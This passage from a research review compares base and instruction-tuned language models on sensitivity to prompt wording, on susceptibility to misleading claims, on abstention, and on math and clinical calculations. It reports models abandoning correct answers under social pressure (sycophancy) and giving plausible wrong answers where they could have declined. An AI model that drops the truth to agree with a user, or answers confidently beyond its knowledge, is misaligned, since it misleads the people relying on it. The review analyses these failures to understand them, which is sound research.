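Prompt-DARE, a variant that drops entries at random in the first step, gave similar results. The table shows the average score out of 100, then the variance.

| Training | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 0.6B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
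|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template per dataset (mean of three runs) | 48.2 / 0.128 | 51.7 / 0.136 | 63.4 / 0.036 | 53.6 / 0.032 |
| Several templates, shuffled | 52.2 / 0.114 | 54.8 / 0.124 | 65.8 / 0.031 | 59.9 / 0.033 |
| All templates of an item in one batch | 50.4 / 0.119 | 54.7 / 0.111 | 64.0 / 0.034 | 56.1 / 0.034 |
| The same batches with Prompt-TIES | 50.0 / 0.067 | 54.1 / 0.056 | 64.3 / 0.026 | 55.0 / 0.034 |
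| Contrastive loss | 51.0 / 0.119 | 54.5 / 0.130 | 64.3 / 0.035 | 59.4 / 0.030 |
| Penalty on differing output probabilities | 52.1 / 0.124 | 51.1 / 0.143 | 65.5 / 0.022 | 56.9 / 0.036 |

Training on several shuffled templates instead of one raised every model's average score, but in the small models it lowered variance on the held-out tasks by only about a tenth. On new items from the training tasks, the same change cut variance by more than half, from about 0.07 to 0.03. Using more templates therefore mostly made the models more consistent on wordings they had trained on. The multi-template runs also took more training steps than the single-template runs, though longer training did not improve performance in Sadrieh's initial tests.

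Prompt-TIES roughly halved variance in the two small models. It lowered their average score by about half a point compared with otherwise identical training. Compared with shuffled templates, the score was 2.2 points lower for Llama and 0.7 lower for Qwen. The benefit was less clear in the two 8-billion-parameter models, which Sadrieh trained with low-rank adaptation, the method used for Weber and colleagues' Alpaca models. Sadrieh suspects that the parameters this method adds are unsuitable for merging one by one.

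The halving depends on how Sadrieh scored the answers. Under option scoring, Prompt-TIES lowered variance only from 0.170 to 0.151 for the small Llama and from 0.064 to 0.063 for the small Qwen. Sadrieh prefers to score written answers because people use models that way and because option scoring leaves capable models little room to improve. The second reason does not apply to the small Llama, whose accuracy under option scoring was below 50%.

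A label bias could also lower variance. Sadrieh published answers to six COPA items on which shuffled training had given especially inconsistent answers. Each COPA item asks the model to choose between two possible causes or effects. With Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer under all seven templates for four of the six items. That answer was always the second option, and it was wrong for one of the four. Over all six items, the model chose the second option 36 times out of 42, compared with 21 times after shuffled training. Six hand-picked items cannot establish a bias, but they are a good reason to report accuracy for each answer position alongside the variance.

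### Variety, loss, size and tuning as causes

Choi's small models became much less sensitive to wording without any variety in their training instructions, so variety isn't necessary for a large gain when the tested task is in the training data. Much of that gain probably came from learning the task, since awkward wording easily disrupts a model that can barely do the task. This explanation fails at 8 billion parameters, where the average score still rose but sensitivity did not reliably fall.

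The loss can matter too, but not always in the way it was designed to. In Sadrieh's experiments, the contrastive loss made the hidden states for different wordings more similar at the answer token, as intended, but not at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. Moving the loss to that token made the hidden states similar there in both small models but did not lower variance, so similar hidden states are not enough to make answers consistent. Qwen's average score also fell by 4.4 points.

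The evidence on size is mixed. Before Choi's training, the largest Qwen3 model was much less sensitive than the smallest, and both of Sadrieh's larger models had much lower variance in their written answers than the smaller ones. Under option scoring, however, single-template training gave an average variance of 0.159 at both Llama sizes. Sadrieh also trained the larger models by a different method, so size was not the only difference.

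Only the study of loss weights compares tuned models with untuned ones, so it offers the most direct evidence here on whether tuning itself raises sensitivity. Tuning did raise sensitivity for Llama 3 8B, but on an index that also counts harmless changes in phrasing. Choi and Yan and colleagues started from tuned models, and Sadrieh reports no scores for the base checkpoints before training.

None of the four studies reports results on HANS or tests whether a model with lower variance also relies less on heuristics. Sadrieh's training data includes PAWS and adversarial question answering. ANLI is held out, but its accuracy is reported only as part of an average over eleven datasets. Sadrieh has released the trained checkpoints, none of which was tuned on an inference dataset. Running them on HANS with several templates, and reporting accuracy separately for each label, would show whether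 the training that reduced variance also reduced reliance on word overlap.

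## Size and tuning compared on misleading claims and altered problems

Studies of other tasks have varied both size and tuning, and they cover more models than the comparisons on HANS and PAWS. When a prompt contains a misleading claim, tuning usually makes large models more robust but can make small ones much less robust. On mathematics and clinical calculations, base models have beaten their tuned versions by wide margins, though much of the gap probably comes from unequal test conditions.

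### When a misleading claim changes an answer

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied how models respond when a prompt endorses a false answer to a question they can answer correctly. They tested 56 open checkpoints from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each item offered the right answer and a plausible wrong one as lettered options. The researchers kept an item only if the model preferred the right answer under a neutral prompt and also produced it at least once in 20 written attempts.

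They then added one of 13 kinds of social pressure, eight of which endorsed the wrong answer. An expert's endorsement changed 55% of answers, a random person's testimonial 46%, and a majority opinion only 21%. When the user stated the false belief, the share of changed answers rose from 17% for a very unsure user to 47% for a very sure one. The other five kinds were controls that endorsed no answer, such as a user claiming to be a professor, and each changed fewer than 1% of answers.

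The measure behind these rates is the model's margin for the truth,

*S* = ln *P*(right answer) − ln *P*(wrong answer),

averaged over both orders of the options. Let *S*₀ be the margin under the neutral prompt and *S*ₜ the margin under pressure. De Marez and colleagues call *S*₀ the truth margin, and the change *S*ₜ − *S*₀ shows how sensitive the model is to pressure. An answer flips when *S*₀ is positive and *S*ₜ is negative.

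Suppose an expert's misleading claim lowers the truth margin, the log-odds of the right answer, by 1. A model that starts at 1.5 falls to 0.5, so its probability of giving the right answer drops from 82% to 62% and it keeps its answer. A model that starts at 0.5 falls to −0.5, so its probability drops from 62% to 38% and it flips, even though the claim lowered both margins equally. Tuning could therefore prevent flips by raising the initial margin, by reducing the claim's effect, or both.

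### Tuning helps large models more reliably

De Marez and colleagues compared models by their flip rates under whichever pressure harmed each model most. A regression on size, tuning, family, and the interaction between size and tuning explained about 59% of the variation between models (95% interval 39% to 78%). Size and its interaction with tuning accounted for 63% of the explained variation, and an effect of tuning that was the same at every size accounted for 15%.

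The 63% share includes the interaction, which is how much the effect of tuning depends on size. The researchers could not reliably separate this interaction from the effect of size alone, so these shares do not mean that size matters four times as much as tuning.

The matched pairs are easier to interpret. The tuned model was more robust in 17 of 23 pairs. Of the six exceptions, five had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the other was Qwen3 14B. Among pairs below 7 billion parameters, tuning raised the worst-case flip rate by a median of 42 points where it hurt and lowered it by a median of 9 points where it helped. Tuning also hurt the smaller models in the earlier FLAN experiments, though the measure there was average accuracy on new tasks.

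On items that both models in a pair could answer correctly, the average flip rate fell from 23.3% before tuning to 16.3% after. The drop was 9.1 points when the pressure came from a user's stated belief, 6.3 for appeals to other people's authority, and a negligible 0.7 for a bribe. The items come from only 87 questions. The overall drop of 7 points holds up when the researchers resample questions but not when they resample model pairs, so it may not apply to other models.

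### A larger margin, not less sensitivity

Tuning raised the median truth margin by 10.75, which multiplies the odds of the right answer by more than 40,000. It also increased the shift under pressure by 2.67. Both figures are hard to interpret because tuned models generally have more extreme probabilities, and their margins are spread 3.9 times as widely as those of base models. If tuning only multiplied every margin and shift by four, no answer would change.

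De Marez and colleagues therefore also divided the figures by the spread of each model's margins. On this scale, the gain in truth margin was 1.10 standard deviations, still clearly positive, while the difference in sensitivity was 0.15 and indistinguishable from zero. Tuned models seem to resist false claims because they start out more confident in the truth, not because a claim has less effect relative to that confidence. At 2 billion parameters or fewer, however, tuned models were more sensitive even on this scale, which helps explain why tuning hurt some of them.

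Some of the gain in margin may come from better handling of the question format, because the base models received lettered questions without solved examples. The filter removed items they got wrong, but a model that handles the format poorly could still favor the right letter by only a small margin and switch answers easily. Repeating the test with a few neutral examples in the prompt would show how much of the difference remains.

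For most families, "tuned" here means the developer's finished model, so the results do not isolate instruction tuning.

### How base models improve while their flip rate stays flat

Flip rates fell clearly with size among tuned models but hardly changed among base models. Judging by the margins, though, scale alone does seem to affect robustness. The table shows median changes from the smallest to the largest model in a family. A positive change in the sensitivity term means that pressure does less harm.

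| Models | Truth margin | Sensitivity term | Margin under pressure | Items on which the larger model had the higher margin under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | +2.88 | −0.85 | +2.19 | 81.0% |
| Tuned | +7.68 | +1.44 | +9.55 | 94.1% |

Larger base models are more confident in the truth but also slightly more sensitive to pressure. An invented example with three items shows how their margins can improve without a change in the flip rate:

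| Item | Small base model: *S*₀ → *S*ₜ | Large base model: *S*₀ → *S*ₜ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 → 1 | 5 → 3 |
| B | 1 → −0.5 (flips) | 3 → 1 |
| C | 1 → 0.5 | 1.5 → −0.5 (flips) |

Each model flips on one of three items, but the average margin under pressure rises from 0.33 to 1.17. The flip rate counts only items whose margin crosses zero, so it does not reflect the improvement on item A.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because the larger base models in the study kept 716 answers that the smaller ones changed, and changed only 129 that the smaller ones kept. Scale therefore reduced flips on shared items. The flat trend comes from a separate calculation that uses every item each model could answer correctly. A larger model can answer more items, and if some of the additional answers are easily changed, they would keep its flip rate up.

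### Wrong answers in place of non-answers

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, examined whether 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families guess or decline when they do not know an answer. The tasks were addition, anagrams, questions about nearby cities, science questions, and practical edits such as reformatting data. The researchers worded every item in 15 natural ways and classified about 4.2 million replies as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

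Both larger and tuned models gave more correct answers. But tuned models also gave more incorrect ones, because they avoided answering much less often. Among base models, too, the share of incorrect answers rose with scale. To separate this from accuracy, Zhou and colleagues calculated

incorrect / (incorrect + avoidant),

the share of failures in which the model gives a wrong answer. Suppose that out of 100 questions a base model gets 20 right, 20 wrong and avoids 60, while its tuned version gets 50 right, 45 wrong and avoids 5. Tuning has more than doubled the number of correct answers, but wrong answers now make up 90% of failures instead of 25%.

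Zhou and colleagues, however, counted as "avoidance" any output that could not be an answer, such as an irrelevant continuation of the prompt. Most avoidance by base models was of this kind rather than caution. Tuned models avoided questions less often, but when they did, they were more likely to admit that they did not know. Much of the apparent loss of caution therefore comes from learning to answer in the expected form. The change can still matter to users, who will notice an irrelevant continuation more easily than a plausible wrong answer. In a separate experiment, people often accepted wrong answers as correct, even on items they considered difficult.

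Nine of the comparisons are close to matched pairs: Llama 2 and its chat version at three sizes, and BLOOM and BLOOMZ at six. BLOOMZ had only multitask instruction tuning, whereas Llama 2 Chat also had preference and safety training. The GPT models differ in too many undisclosed ways to separate the causes. *SCIRIGOR* (2026), a benchmark of scientific data analysis, recalculates the published scores, giving each family equal weight. It finds the same overall pattern but notes that such averages cannot identify a causal effect of tuning.

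### Stability across wordings

Zhou and colleagues also measured whether an item that a model answers correctly under one wording stays correct under another. Their measure is

stability = ½ [*P*(correct under *p*′ | correct under *p*) + *P*(not correct under *p*′ | not correct under *p*)],

where *p* and *p*′ are two wordings drawn at random. It is 0.5 if the result under one wording gives no information about the result under the other, and 1 if the wording never matters. Like accuracy, it ignores changes from one wrong answer to another.

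By this measure, tuned models were generally more stable than base models, and the largest tuned model in each family was the most stable. The improvement was large for GPT and modest for LLaMA. The LLaMA models were very sensitive to wording even on addition, where the request is hard to misunderstand. As on HANS and ANLI, some base models had abilities that showed only with carefully chosen prompts.

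The more stable models still made errors on easy items. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest items of any task, after scores on the science questions were corrected for guessing. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on items of medium or high difficulty.

### Replies and later tests of abstention

*Nature* published the study but does not appear to have carried a formal reply to it. The specialists quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) mostly praised the work but noted that its models were already dated. Andreas Kaltenbrunner objected that additions, anagrams and geography are unusually hard for language models and that few people use the models for such tasks. Pablo Haya tried some of the study's example prompts on OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before answering, and found that it did significantly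 better where GPT-4 had failed. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues gave dozens of examples of similar failures in o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Because the examples on both sides were hand-picked, they cannot show how common the failures are.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test, using over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog and provides the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. A language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and its judgements matched those of human markers 88% of the time.

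Increasing the size of tuned Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on abstention. To study training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared Tülu 3 checkpoints, starting with the Llama 3.1 base model. Supervised tuning and preference tuning made the models abstain more often on most kinds of unanswerable question, but supervised tuning sharply reduced abstention on questions with missing context. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers then reduced abstention. Two models with further training to reason abstained 24% less on average than the tuned models they started from.

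Supervised tuning can therefore increase deliberate abstention while reducing the non-answers that Zhou and colleagues counted. The effect probably depends on the tuning data, since tuned models differ widely. In *Know2Guess* (2026), FLAN models almost never abstained, and Llama 3 8B did so on only 11% of the items where it should have. Qwen3 8B abstained on all of those items, but also on 36% of the items it should have answered. Size has no consistent effect either. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about concepts that do not exist, found that Qwen3 models' abstention generally improved with size up to 14 billion parameters but was much worse at 32 billion.

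### Mathematics and clinical calculations

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results in favour of base models. It compares eight base models, from 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters, with their tuned versions. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the base model did better in seven of the eight pairs when the prompt contained no solved examples. The table shows some of the scores.

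| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, eight examples | Tuned, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 86.5% | 84.8% | 83.3% | 85.8% |
| Llama 3 3B | 56.7% | 61.9% | 73.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7% | 67.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8% | 58.2% | 95.4% | 91.5% |
| Kimi K2, 1 trillion | 98.9% | 67.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |

Munjal and colleagues suggest that tuned models depend on particular patterns of prompting. But these figures are the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 20 attempts, and the researchers generated those attempts differently for base and tuned models. They forced each base-model attempt to begin with a different likely first token, which produces varied solutions. They sampled the tuned models at a temperature of 0.05, so low that the 20 attempts would often be nearly identical.

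If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰.

At *p* = 0.1, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 88%, but it is only 10% if all 20 attempts are the same. So the zero-shot gap could arise even between two models that are equally good on a single attempt. Munjal and colleagues left the obvious control, sampling both models the same way, to future work.

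The answer formats also differed. Tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer in a structured format called JSON, whereas a small language model extracted the base models' answers from free text. A format problem would explain an odd result in the table. Without examples, the tuned Kimi K2 scored 17 points below a tuned model with less than a thousandth of its parameters. With eight examples it gained 28 points, more than a model of that size should learn from examples of school mathematics.

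On MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations, base models led in six of the eight pairs when prompts contained no examples. The two largest gaps, 33 points for Llama 3 3B and 23 for SmolLM 3B, are doubtful. These two base models come from different developers, but their scores are identical in six of seven categories and differ by less than a point in the seventh. Base scores also repeat exactly between two prompting conditions, and the smallest Qwen3 base model's scores with one example match the 8-billion-parameter model's scores without examples. Some rows may have been copied by mistake.

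Base models did better on diagnosis and risk in all eight pairs, including the two where the tuned model did better overall. Clinical scoring rules often produce small whole numbers, so 20 varied attempts have a good chance of including the right answer by luck.

Grading was another source of uncertainty. On Math-500, a harder set of mathematics problems, the base version of Qwen3 14B led its tuned version by 10.8 points with one automatic grader and by 0.8 with another. One grader treated two ways of typesetting the same fraction as different answers. Tuning still raised the smaller Llama 3 3B's score by more than 30 points with either grader but made almost no difference to the larger Kimi K2.

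The researchers also used Math-Perturb Hard, which alters problems so that a memorised solution method no longer works. Qwen3 14B fell from 78.0% on Math-500 to 39.8% on the altered problems with the first grader, but only from 84.4% to 68.1% with the second. The paper gives scores on the altered set only for tuned models, so its results don't show whether tuning made the drop larger or smaller. The altered problems may also be harder.

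### Using these methods on language challenge sets

The split between margin and sensitivity could help explain results on HANS, where a tuned model may understand the sentences better without being less attracted by shared words. A tester would need two versions of each item. For the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor", the original hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor", and a version with less overlap is "The physician gave the actor money". Neither follows from the premise. With

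*S* = ln *P*(non-entailment) − ln *P*(entailment),

the reworded item gives *S*₀, and the change in *S* on the original item estimates the pull of word overlap. A constant label bias shifts both margins equally and so cancels out of that change. The rewording must not make the inference itself harder, which the tester could check with human readers.

The size at which tuning began to help reliably, about 7 billion parameters, does not necessarily apply to HANS. De Marez and colleagues tested facts the model already knew, with a visible claim added to the prompt. In HANS, the misleading cue is part of the sentences themselves, and the model has to work out the answer from them. Larger and smaller models may differ in that ability in ways that a test of known facts does not reveal.

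Zhou and colleagues' distinction between wrong answers and non-answers applies when models write their replies. If a tester counts everything except "entailment" as non-entailment, a base model that produces irrelevant text will appear to resist the overlap heuristic. Tuning could then lower its score on non-entailment items merely by teaching it to answer. Option scoring avoids this problem.

Success within 20 attempts is never a suitable measure for HANS, because HANS has only two labels and a model guessing at random would pick the right one at least once in more than 99.999% of cases.
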